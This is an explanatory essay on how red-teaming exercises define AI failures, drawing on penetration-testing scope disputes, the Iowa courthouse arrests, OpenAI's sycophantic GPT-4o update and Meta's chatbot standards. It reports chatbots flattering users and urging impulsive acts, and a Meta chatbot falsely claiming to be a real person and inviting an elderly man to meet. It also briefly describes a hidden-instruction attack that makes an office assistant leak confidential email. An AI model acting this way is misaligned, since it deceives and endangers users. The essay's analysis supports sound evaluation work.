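# Who decides what counts as a failure when AI systems are red-teamed

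## What red-teaming is and where a failure gets defined

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults before others do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term's military origin back at least to the 1960s, when the US armed forces had a "red team" model the behaviour of the Soviet Union while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security then adopted the term. In that field, the *red team* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, so that the defenders learn what a real attack would do to them. AI developers borrowed the term from security.

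In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a red-teaming exercise. Their tasks included getting a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence, or to give away a fake credit card number. They worked mostly by typing, and nobody had to break into a network. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to hacking it.

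The security practice most similar to red-teaming is penetration testing. The University at Albany (2019) defines it, in a glossary, as testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. Such a test is comparatively easy to judge because everyone involved can state what a security feature should do, such as stop a certain account from reading a certain file. If the tester reads the file through that account, the feature has failed, and a contract specifies in advance which files and accounts the tester may try. There is no comparable statement of what a chatbot should say to everyone who might write to it. Developers have usage policies, and laws forbid some outputs, but somebody still has to decide whether a given reply breaks the policy. A chatbot may also refuse a prompt once and give full instructions the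 next time, so a tester who saw a failure may be unable to show it to anybody else.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, add that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes that a small code change can often repair, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. A developer who can't repair a fault has an extra reason to argue that it isn't a fault. The paper also draws on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older practice of security red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team and its client agree on written rules of engagement that set how, when and within what limits the test runs. This is partly because an academic who attacks a model on a university computer has no client to negotiate with. Still, the AI literature offers little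 record of anyone agreeing beforehand on what would count as a failure.

Most of these papers take the attacker's point of view, so a "successful" attack in them is a failure of the system. The failure criterion, which papers usually call the "success criterion", is the rule for what behaviour counts as a failure. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, uses it to label each output as a failure or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge labels as system failures.

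In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for. Where a regulation or company policy governs the behaviour, evaluators want to know whether an expert would call the reply a violation, but they get the judge's verdict, which is often a poor substitute. A criterion can also be exact and still useless, as in the paper's example of a rule that a system fails whenever its response contains the word "hibiscus".

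In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) ask whose criterion defines a failure. Everyone can agree that a chatbot has failed if it reveals someone's social security number. But people can easily disagree about how toxic a reply is, or how long testers must try before they may say an attack didn't work, and whoever settles those disagreements partly determines the result.

### What people were doing when they said they were red-teaming

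Feffer and colleagues' 2024 study is dated but still the natural place to start. They examined six red-teaming exercises described in public reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. They also surveyed 104 research papers.

The six exercises had little in common. They differed in their threat models, or descriptions of who might cause harm, by what means and to whom. One of Anthropic's exercises looked for risks to national security, but vaguer searches for "harmful" behaviour in general were more common. Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some were language models prompting other language models. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Developers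 left the target vague in the hope that testers would explore a wide range of risks. But some testers had little time and kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there.

Feffer and colleagues sorted the risks tested in 104 papers by whether people would agree that the behaviour is a fault. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition and its danger, as with hate speech or questions about bomb-making, and "consentive" if people agree and no context could excuse it, as with leaks of private information. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and 2 with neither. So in about four out of five papers, somebody had to make a contestable judgment. Feffer and colleagues concede that the line between the two categories is blurry. They count vulnerable code as consentive,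 for example, but a computer security teacher may want it for a class.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to hold the model back. Only three produced specific examples that the public could read. Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it lack the power to make it happen. Six cases, picked from what companies chose to disclose, can't establish this, but they do show how little readers learned from being told only that a company had red-teamed its model.

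Practitioners also disagreed about what red-teaming is. In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. CSET (2025) reports that participants acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices. They generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods, though some red-teamers and researchers dispute even this. CSET lists what it means to "break" a model and what constitutes a failure as open questions whose answers depend on context. This is partly because testers want different things. A company selling a product may worry about false answers and banned content, while a national-security body may worry about help with biological or chemical weapons, so a transcript that concerns one may not matter to the other.

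Later work suggests that the problem persists. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw the work as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for those that get past a model's safeguards. The other two, who had a background in language processing, saw it as detecting content that fits a ready-made label of harm. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three of those who accepted came from industry, so the findings mainly describe academic practice. A search requires someone to define a successful result, and researchers often leave that to others. For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took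 their definition from earlier work or left it to whatever model did the judging.

AI red-teaming may eventually have a common vocabulary. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have registered a technical specification on the practice, and its planned scope lists definitions and terminology first. Even with a shared definition of red-teaming, each exercise would still need its own definition of failure.

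### Six decisions that define a failure

Between a tester's first odd transcript and the published result, someone decides what counts as a failure. Often it is the tested party, meaning the organisation whose system is being tested, which is usually the developer. Five of the decisions involved are filters, which can remove observations from the count but not add them.

The scope of a red-teaming exercise is the set of systems and features that testers may examine and the methods they may use. According to CSET's workshop account, most exercises cover a single model in isolation, although many of the harms that worry people arise when the model interacts with other software. For example, an app may pass data between a language model and a search engine or a weather service, and testing the model alone won't reveal problems in that exchange. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues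 that the field focuses too much on how models behave and too little on the applications and social settings around them.

Failure is also defined by the harm list, which names and defines the harms testers are asked to find. Leaving a harm off the list can make a system look better than it is. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that a system might appear non-discriminatory only because discrimination wasn't on the red team's agenda.

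The scoring rule determines whether each transcript counts as a failure. It specifies who or what acts as judge, how bad a reply has to be, and perhaps how often the bad reply has to recur. A tester who believes an output meets the rule can send a flaw report, which is a documented claim that the system failed, to the tested party or a third party. The recipient then decides whether the claim is valid, so a tested party that receives the report is judging its own product.

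The last step is publishing the results. Developers often let an external assessor, an outside organisation, test the system or review their safety claims, but a contract may govern what the assessor can say afterwards. There are real reasons to withhold some details. In the national-security exercise that Feffer and colleagues studied, the specifics seemed too sensitive to release without a process for responsible disclosure.

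The threat model affects several of these filters. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* treats it as the core design choice because it limits which tests are in scope and defines what makes an output harmful. In one of its examples, attackers plant hidden instructions to make an office assistant with access to company email send them confidential data. In another, a general chatbot gives ordinary users false legal advice, with no attacker involved. A team using only the first threat model could see false legal advice and not record it as a failure.

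The sixth decision, the instructions to testers, steers where people look, so it affects which failures are found rather than removing any from the count. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen dimensions along which instructions vary, including length, worked examples and whether they define harm at all. They conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms testers weren't asked to look for. This goes further than the familiar warning that testing can't prove safety, because even a long and diligent search may reveal little about a harm outside its instructions.

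### From 200 transcripts to 10

In an invented example, a bank's app has a chatbot that an outside company developed. Testers log 200 transcripts in which something went wrong. Five decisions follow, and somebody could give a decent reason for each.

| Decision | The reason for it | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scope leaves out the payment tool | It moves real money, and another team tests it | 80 | 120 |
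| The harm list omits bad financial advice | Specialists disagree on what bad advice is, and these testers aren't specialists | 60 | 60 |
| The scoring rule counts only failures that recur | Engineers struggle to fix what they can't reproduce | 30 | 30 |
| The developer rejects reports of intended behaviour | The developer knows what it designed | 12 | 18 |
| The contract keeps some findings private | Details of an open weakness would help thieves | 8 | 10 |

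The public sees 10, or 5% of what the testers logged, and nobody in the story has lied or even behaved oddly.

The reproducibility rule is probably the easiest of the five to defend. It suits an engineer who has to find the cause of a fault, but it is a poor guide to how many customers the fault will reach. If the rule requires a failure to appear in at least three of five reruns, a fault that turns up independently in one run out of twenty will meet it only a little more than one time in a thousand. But if 10,000 customers ask the question that triggers the fault, about 500 will get the bad answer.

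A different bank whose testers logged 12 problems and whose contract kept two private would also publish "10", so a reader who has only that figure couldn't tell the two chatbots apart. Publishing the rules would help somewhat, because the reader would at least know that nobody had counted the payment tool's failures. But the reader still wouldn't know about the 80, because a rule that excludes a feature doesn't show how often it fails. The reader would need the count at every stage to learn that.

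Those counts also depend on the order of the exclusions. A transcript can involve both the payment tool and bad financial advice, but it counts only toward the first exclusion that covers it. If the harm list had come before the scope, it might have removed 90 transcripts instead of 60, with the same 10 left at the end. A developer who wants one exclusion to look minor can apply it late.

The example also gives the reader more information than most real exercises do, because it starts from a known set of 200 transcripts. The scope and list of harms are normally set before anyone types a prompt, so they also affect which transcripts exist. Testers who aren't allowed to use the payment tool produce no transcripts about it, and testers told to play fraudsters may never ask what a confused pensioner would ask, which leaves no transcripts of those tests for anyone to request.

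## Setting the scope: disputes in penetration testing

Penetration testers have argued about scope for much longer than AI developers have, and they have a written procedure for settling it before a test begins. The procedure is in *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the section on preparation in the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide by practising testers. It leads to an agreement between a client and a testing firm. Much of the trouble comes from people who aren't party to that agreement but rely on the result or own part of what the testers attack.

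### What the client agrees to

PTES recommends separate meetings for the scope, the rules of engagement and the costs, because a discussion of all three easily gets muddled.

The client first answers a questionnaire about why it wants the test, whether a regulation requires one, and how many network addresses, login systems or buildings the testers should cover. The client also says whether testers who get into a machine should stop there or try to take full control of it. For a physical break-in, the questions include whether the guards carry weapons and whether the testers may pick locks. The client's system administrators answer their own questions, including which systems tend to crash and which ones the client doesn't own. Those two questions probably account for a lot of exclusions from the test.

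Some clients expect testers to find the network without a list of targets, because a real attacker wouldn't get one. PTES concedes that this would be ideal but puts the legal risk first, since testers who guess which machines are the client's may break into one that belongs to a hospital or a government agency. The client's permission doesn't remove this risk, because many companies rent their servers or email and can't give permission on a supplier's behalf. A cloud provider may keep several customers' data on the same hardware, so the testers need the provider's consent too. They also have to check the law in every country where the servers are, and they shouldn't count on their employer to take the blame if they break it.

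The rules of engagement set the timetable, the hours of work and how often the testers report back. They also cover how to prove a break-in without doing harm. For example, testers who reach medical records shouldn't download them, but can screenshot the file permissions instead. PTES compares this to proving the vault door was open without taking any money. If the testers plan to trick employees, the client has to approve the cover story in writing.

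Finally, the client should sign a document that gives permission to test before any testing begins. In it, the client sets out the scope, acknowledges that testing can make systems unstable, and frees the testers from liability for crashes. Testers who break into buildings may also carry a letter of authorisation, naming people who can vouch for them, to show anyone who catches them.

There are good reasons for the client to sign and pay. Without the owner's consent, the attack could be a crime, and if a server goes down, the owner loses business. The client also wants the findings for its own use. But the price affects how thorough the test is. In PTES's example, a client pays $100,000 for tests of 100 network addresses, or $1,000 each. If another client wants a test of one critical application at a single address, $1,000 won't cover the work, and testers who undercharge have a motive to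 do an incomplete job. Readers therefore can't judge from a list of targets how thoroughly each one was tested.

PTES does take one decision away from the client. Testers who find illegal material, such as child abuse images, must tell the police first and the client second, and must not take the client's instructions about it. PTES has no comparable rule to protect investors, customers or anyone else who might rely on the findings.

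### The 2006 argument about fraud

In May 2006, subscribers to the Penetration Testing mailing list argued about whether a client could honestly limit a test at all. One of them, who posted as mr.nasty (2006), called such limits as absurd as legally shredding audit papers, and followed up with a longer post the next day. Together the two posts make roughly this argument:

1. Companies usually commission a penetration test as part of the checks that support a financial audit.
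2. Before auditors can test a company's transactions, they need to know how far they can trust its computer systems.
3. A company that restricts the penetration test to get a favourable result gives the auditors too much confidence, and they calculate the wrong sample of transactions to check.
4. Shareholders and taxpayers never read the penetration test. They rely on the financial statements.
5. Financial statements should disclose any constraints on the audit. A company that hides the constraints on its penetration test misleads the same readers, and that is fraud.

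As evidence, mr.nasty described clients who restricted testers to a single network address. On one job, the rules forbade mr.nasty to connect to the network or touch a keyboard. Instead, mr.nasty got in by deception and took a file of passwords in front of the director and the chief of security. This example rather undercuts the argument, because the limits didn't hide the weakness.

Ivan Arce, the chief technology officer of Core Security Technologies, couldn't see how defining a scope beforehand led to fraud. Arce (2006) replied that an agreed scope gives tester and client the same idea of what is important and what is allowed, and helps them plan their resources. A client can still choose a scope with no restrictions, but then the tester does whatever they like. Unless the two have a long and good relationship, neither can easily judge what such work should cost or what it was worth.

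Sierchio (2006), an independent consultant, raised another kind of fraud. He wrote that in some US states a client can sue a tester for going beyond what the client consented to, and that the case might bankrupt even a consultant who wins. Arce replied that this was a separate matter. That is true, but the risk of such a lawsuit explains why a tester may want a precise written scope as much as the client does.

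The best-informed reply came from Herrera (2006), who had managed security assessments for audits at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Herrera denied that these assessments were penetration tests. The auditor wants to know whether to rely on the systems behind the financial records. Shared passwords can be reason enough not to, even if nobody breaks in, while a dramatic break-in to some other machine may be irrelevant. A scope is therefore essential, but Herrera saw a problem with either the client or the tester setting it, and thought the financial auditor should choose the systems because the auditor has to rely on the answer. Some financial authorities now have a similar role in tests of banks, where they must validate the scope.

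Herrera's experience counts heavily against the first step of mr.nasty's argument, but the rest doesn't depend on audits and applies to anyone who relies on a test without knowing its limits, such as a customer who reads that a product "passed". Arce didn't answer that version. He noticed that the accusation depended on keeping the results from the public, but then he defended scopes in general, which mr.nasty had invited by calling them absurd in general. "Fraud" is also too strong a word, since it normally requires an intent to deceive, and a client may have left a system out for a good reason. The objection to undisclosed limits still holds, because they can mislead people even when there were good reasons for them.

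Herrera doubted that disclosure would help, because taxpayers and shareholders would understand little of something so technical. That's probably true of a list of network addresses, but most shareholders would understand a sentence such as "we did not test the payment system".

Some testing firms disclose limits on their tests. A sample report by Abacus Group (2025) warns that its findings may not be exhaustive and cover only targets within the signed rules of engagement or ones that the client's contact approved during the test. The client has a copy of those rules and can tell what the limits were, but anyone who read the report without them would learn only that the test had limits.

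### Boundaries that attackers ignore

Many limits are hard to object to. A test that floods a service with traffic could take it offline, so PTES recommends running it on an identical copy. Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have exclusions too. A regulator may also accept some limits. In 2025, the UK's data protection regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over data breaches. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the decision, *ICO fines Capita 14m for data breaches*, the regulator found that Capita should have done more penetration testing but acknowledged that some high-risk systems may be out of scope.

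Attackers have no reason to respect the scope of a test. A client may put an old, unpatched server off limits because a test could crash it. The same server is probably attractive to an intruder, since old software tends to have well-known vulnerabilities.

Other limits have more to do with office politics. In *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments*, Zeltser points out that many companies test web applications and network services separately because different teams maintain them. The money comes from different budgets, and different people will take the blame for what the testers find. An intruder could use a hole in one to reach the other, so neither test looks much like a real attack. Zeltser would rather have the teams pool their budgets and commission a single test.

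It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw is in scope. Zeltser borrows an example from Jake Williams, another security specialist. Suppose web applications are out of scope, but the testers find a flaw that lets an intruder run code on the server. The flaw is in PHP, a programming language that many web applications use. Is it out of scope too? One way to decide is to ask whether the client is responsible for patching it, though Zeltser admits that this isn't a satisfying answer.

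Williams reports every problem the testers find, including those out of scope. This is worth copying in AI tests, where a tester may well notice a harm that nobody listed. But it reveals little about a system the testers have agreed not to touch.

The choice of tools can narrow a test further. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a red team to break into its vault. If the bank worries most about burglars, it may give the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about someone persuading an employee to open the vault, it may give the team personnel files. Lockpicks could spoil the second test, because employees may get suspicious of a visitor who carries them. If the team with lockpicks and rope fails, the bank has some evidence that its locks and walls work, but none about its staff. It could still truthfully announce that a red team had failed to get into the vault, and most people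 would assume the test covered both.

Software can restrict an AI red team in the same way. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. Some send the model a ready-made set of prompts, which is convenient but fixes the threat model. Others let a team design its own tests if someone on the team can write code. A team without programmers has to accept the toolmaker's threat model, so someone who never saw the contract may set part of the scope. For example, a team using a tool built for the hidden-instructions attack on an office assistant won't learn much about whether the assistant might destroy the company's digital infrastructure on its own.

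### The Iowa courthouse break-in

People who agree to a signed scope can still interpret it differently. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings, as it had in 2015. Police arrested two of Coalfire's testers during the job. Much of the detail here comes from DeMercurio and Wynn's *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court filing from the testers' later lawsuit against the county and its sheriff. It's one side's account, but it cites contract documents, sworn testimony and police video throughout.

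The rules of engagement were 28 pages long. According to Darknet Diaries, a podcast that interviewed both testers, the rules allowed them to follow employees through doors, search the rubbish and pick locks, but not to disable alarms. They were to test three of five listed buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse, between 8 and 13 September, according to the filing. The client didn't want local police to know in advance. Its employees signed a letter of authorisation for the testers to carry.

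On the night of 10 September, DeMercurio and Wynn found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed and locked it, got in anyway, set off the alarm and waited for the police. The officers read the letter and phoned one of its signatories, who confirmed the job. A deputy told the pair they could go. Two minutes later Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, objected that the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered his deputies to arrest them. They spent about 20 hours in jail on accusations of burglary and possessing burglar's tools, and a magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each.

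The state, Coalfire's client, then disputed the scope, saying it had hired the company to test electronic access to court records, not to force entry into a building. But as Hanson (2019) reported in *Courthouse break-ins appear part of Iowa security contract*, the contract described a physical test of "facilities/buildings/locations", and Coalfire planned to look for paper documents at that courthouse. On the morning before the arrests, a Judicial Branch employee had congratulated the testers on getting into another building undetected. That employee may not have spoken for the whole administration, but somebody there knew about the break-ins and didn't object. A week after the arrests, Coalfire (2019) conceded that the two organisations had "different interpretations of the scope".

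The paperwork was poor on testing hours. One clause put testing between 6am and 6pm Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. Another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening", but the officers met the pair at about 12:40am. Wynn told Darknet Diaries that the client had asked by phone for a focus on after-hours testing, but that nobody had put this in the document. DeMercurio said that a contract recording the whole conversation would have been a hundred pages long. The county later admitted in its answer to the lawsuit that the pair had gone to the courthouse on "the evening of September 10-11".

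State court officials hired an outside law firm to investigate. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the firm found ambiguous language, poor supervision and misunderstandings about after-hours testing, but no ill intent by Coalfire or the administrators. The firm thought the greatest problem was that they hadn't considered the effect on the counties, which provide security for their courthouses. It couldn't determine whether the state's authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The inquiry fell short of a neutral ruling because one party to the contract commissioned it and the county attorney's office gave it no information.

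The arrests had much more to do with authority than with the wording of the contract. In the police video described in the filing, Leonard complained that the state couldn't let anyone into a county building, and a sergeant at the scene later agreed under oath that this was the essence of the argument. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) likewise reports that Leonard claimed to be the only person who could authorise such work. According to the filing, he raised his objections about hours, tools and alarms after the arrests. The sheriff's permission would have kept the testers out of jail, but a better-drafted clause on hours probably wouldn't have. Leonard told a security conference that November that he would have helped if he had known about the test, although telling him would have gone against the client's wish to keep it from the police.

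This is the third-party problem PTES describes, since the client gave permission to test a building it didn't fully control. A company that commissions a test of its chatbot could face a milder version of this problem if another developer owns the underlying model. The company can authorize testing of its own app, but it can't waive the developer's terms of use.

The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019 and dropped them early in 2020. According to Security Today (2020), the court system still said that the testers had acted outside the contract. The testers sued, and on 21 January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. In Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts. The settlement didn't decide what the contract had meant. By then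 the testers had spent more than six years on the case, and DeMercurio had struggled to find another job in penetration testing because of it. The Judicial Branch, whose employees had agreed on the scope and signed the letter, had immunity.

The dispute also changed what later testers in Iowa could look for. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) reports that the pair got into every building they tested, often by trivial means. In October 2019, the Iowa Supreme Court prohibited testers from physically breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. A test under those rules can't show whether a burglar could get in at night.

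## Choosing the harms and instructing the testers

A signed scope lists the systems testers may attack, but testers of a chatbot also need to know which replies to look for. The tested party usually tells them this too, drawing up the harm list and writing the instructions they read before they start. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that the big AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely discuss how they decide what is harmful.

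### Where a harm list comes from

The obvious starting point is the developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Testers can easily turn a ban on planning fraud with a chatbot, for example, into a test of whether the chatbot will help. But because companies write these policies to restrain customers, a harm list that starts from one will probably include a lot about malicious users and little about customers who do nothing wrong and are harmed.

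Developers improvised much of the rest. Gillespie and colleagues describe red teams that started work while design teams were still working out which harms to look for, so the red teams made up their own lists. These lists came to resemble the ones social media companies use to moderate posts, covering graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm and misinformation. The essay's four authors work at Microsoft Research but used no inside information and collected no new data for it, so their history is plausible but thinly documented.

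Borrowing harm categories from content moderation makes sense because companies already employ people who know them. When OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the industry's name for policing abuse on a platform. But moderators mostly judge one post at a time. A chatbot may talk to the same person every day for months, and it can do harm without writing a message that a moderator would remove. For example, it can agree with whatever its user says, which the list above doesn't cover.

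Complaints and bad press add more harms to the list. Social media companies often learned what was on their platforms from angry users and technology reporters, and Gillespie and colleagues think the same pressure has driven AI red-teaming. If so, the list depends on whose complaints the company takes seriously. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a poor record of handling complaints about fraud. According to internal documents described in Reuters articles, which are reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* (2026), Meta told staff in 2022 to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, since these could upset public figures and advertisers. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the about 100,000 valid reports that ordinary users filed each week about fraudsters who had messaged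 them. A Meta spokesman said the documents gave a selective view.

Employees fill some of the remaining gaps with their own sense of what is harmful. In the early days of social media, moderators worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and platforms that relied on their own engineers often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. OpenAI said it began testing GPT-4 with a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest and adjusted along the way. That approach is sensible, but it gives the people who form the first hypothesis a lot of influence over where testers look.

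A team can also adopt an existing list of harms. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compared the main red-teaming datasets and traced the harm categories of one, HarmBench, to earlier taxonomies and academic frameworks. When lists are built this way, a harm missing from one can be left out of the next without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter. Red-teamers inside companies may not be well placed to notice these omissions. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming in organisations, describes people who have to work with varying definitions of harm and too little guidance or research on users.

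Lists from all these sources consist mainly of bad outputs. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta object to this in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and argue that a red team should start work before there is a model to attack. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and give the team questions to ask at each. At inception, the people responsible should write down what the system must never do. At the design stage, the team asks how users might come to rely too much on the system. After launch, it asks whether anyone would notice a gradual change in the system's behaviour.

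The three authors also distinguish a system's immediate outputs, such as a toxic reply, from "second-order effects", such as a change in how its users behave. A tester can find a toxic reply in an afternoon, but a change in users' behaviour may take months of real use to detect, which is longer than most red-teaming exercises last.

Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works. The paper concedes that the proposal would require companies to reorganise, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that someone still has to build the tools for tracing faults across a whole system. A developer could fairly reply that much of the proposal is ordinary risk management under another name. Even so, two cases from 2025 suggest that the paper's criticism of narrow testing is right.

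### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, between 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

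OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company checked before releasing the update. Automated tests covered areas including maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Staff who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users to compare their reactions with reactions to the old version.

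None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it, staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. Nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy either, but some reported that the model "felt" slightly off.

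OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed good test results and users who liked the update. It released the update and later admitted this was a mistake.

Testers still noticed that something was wrong, but the narrow list left them without a measurement to weigh against the good results, and OpenAI had no rule that let their unease delay the release. The trial with users was misleading because people tend to like agreement, and a model that has learned to please them will probably do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the update, and it thinks this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

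A sycophancy test would probably have helped, but listing a harm isn't always enough. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. A reader who sees "deception" on a harm list still needs to know what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

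The case is limited as evidence about red-teaming because OpenAI doesn't say whether it red-teamed this update, though it does red-team its frontier models and risky new products. OpenAI is also the only source for what its testers noticed and how it weighed their views. Still, its account is embarrassing enough that it's probably accurate on the main point.

### What Meta's standards allowed

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots used it to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. According to the document, an acceptable reply wasn't necessarily an ideal one.

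Under these standards, a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception that allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals because, according to the document, Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate.

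Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not change the other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the new version.

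If Stone was right, Meta had two contradictory rules, and the verdict on a transcript depended on which one the reviewer used. It is hard to believe that the worked examples were "erroneous" when the document contained several and three departments had approved it, although people who sign off on 200 pages may not read every example.

It's also unclear what Meta's red team did with the standards, since Reuters described only their use in building and training chatbots. A tester who applied them as written would have had to pass a chatbot that held a romantic conversation with a 14-year-old. Markey (2025), a US senator, wrote to Meta that September to ask whether it used the document at any point in red-teaming, whether red-teamers could see it, and how examples got into it. These are good questions to ask any developer.

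Reuters also found no restriction in the standards on chatbots telling users they were real people or inviting them to meet. In March 2025, a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie did both with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had had a stroke and was having bouts of confusion. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it assured him that it was and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

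Majumdar and his co-authors' point about the system around the model applies here. Wongbandue met the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, in the same inbox as his family and friends. Its profile had a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, and the letters "AI" in small type under the name. A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A tester who had only the model could have found that it falsely claimed to be a real person, but would not have seen the tick that made the claim easier to believe.

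Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. The characters often suggested meeting in person without prompting, and reassured the reporter that they were real. The reporter didn't need special access or much technical skill to find this, but did have to think of looking for it.

### Missing from the list or allowed by the policy

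These cases involve different kinds of gap, and a longer harm list fixes only some of them.

| Behaviour | The developer's rule at the time | What a tester could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users and encourages impulsive acts | OpenAI discouraged it but had no release test for it | Cite the rule, without a measurement to support the complaint |
| A Meta chatbot claims to be a real person and suggests meeting | The content standards had no restriction on it | Report it and hope that someone writes a rule |
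| A Meta chatbot has a romantic conversation with a child | The content standards allowed it, though Meta says its other policies didn't | Argue that the standards are wrong |
| A Meta chatbot gives false medical information | The content standards allowed it | Argue that the standards are wrong |

A developer can address a harm nobody thought of by adding it to the list or by asking testers to report anything that worries them. More testing does little about behaviour that the policy allows, because a judge who followed the policy would pass every transcript of it. Somebody with authority over the policy has to change it, as happened at Meta after a reporter asked questions.

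Anyone who commissions a test should ask for the developer's content policy as well as the harm list, because the list alone doesn't show whether a missing harm was overlooked or deliberately allowed.

Sometimes even the people who write the rules may not know whether they left out a harm deliberately or by accident. Police in Singapore once sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23%, or about 34, broke the company's rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. They included promotions for fake concert tickets and job adverts from people who falsely claimed to represent big technology companies. Presumably nobody at Meta had decided to allow fake tickets, but the rules didn't cover them, so a count of violations would have been as low as if somebody had.

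### The case for a short, precise list

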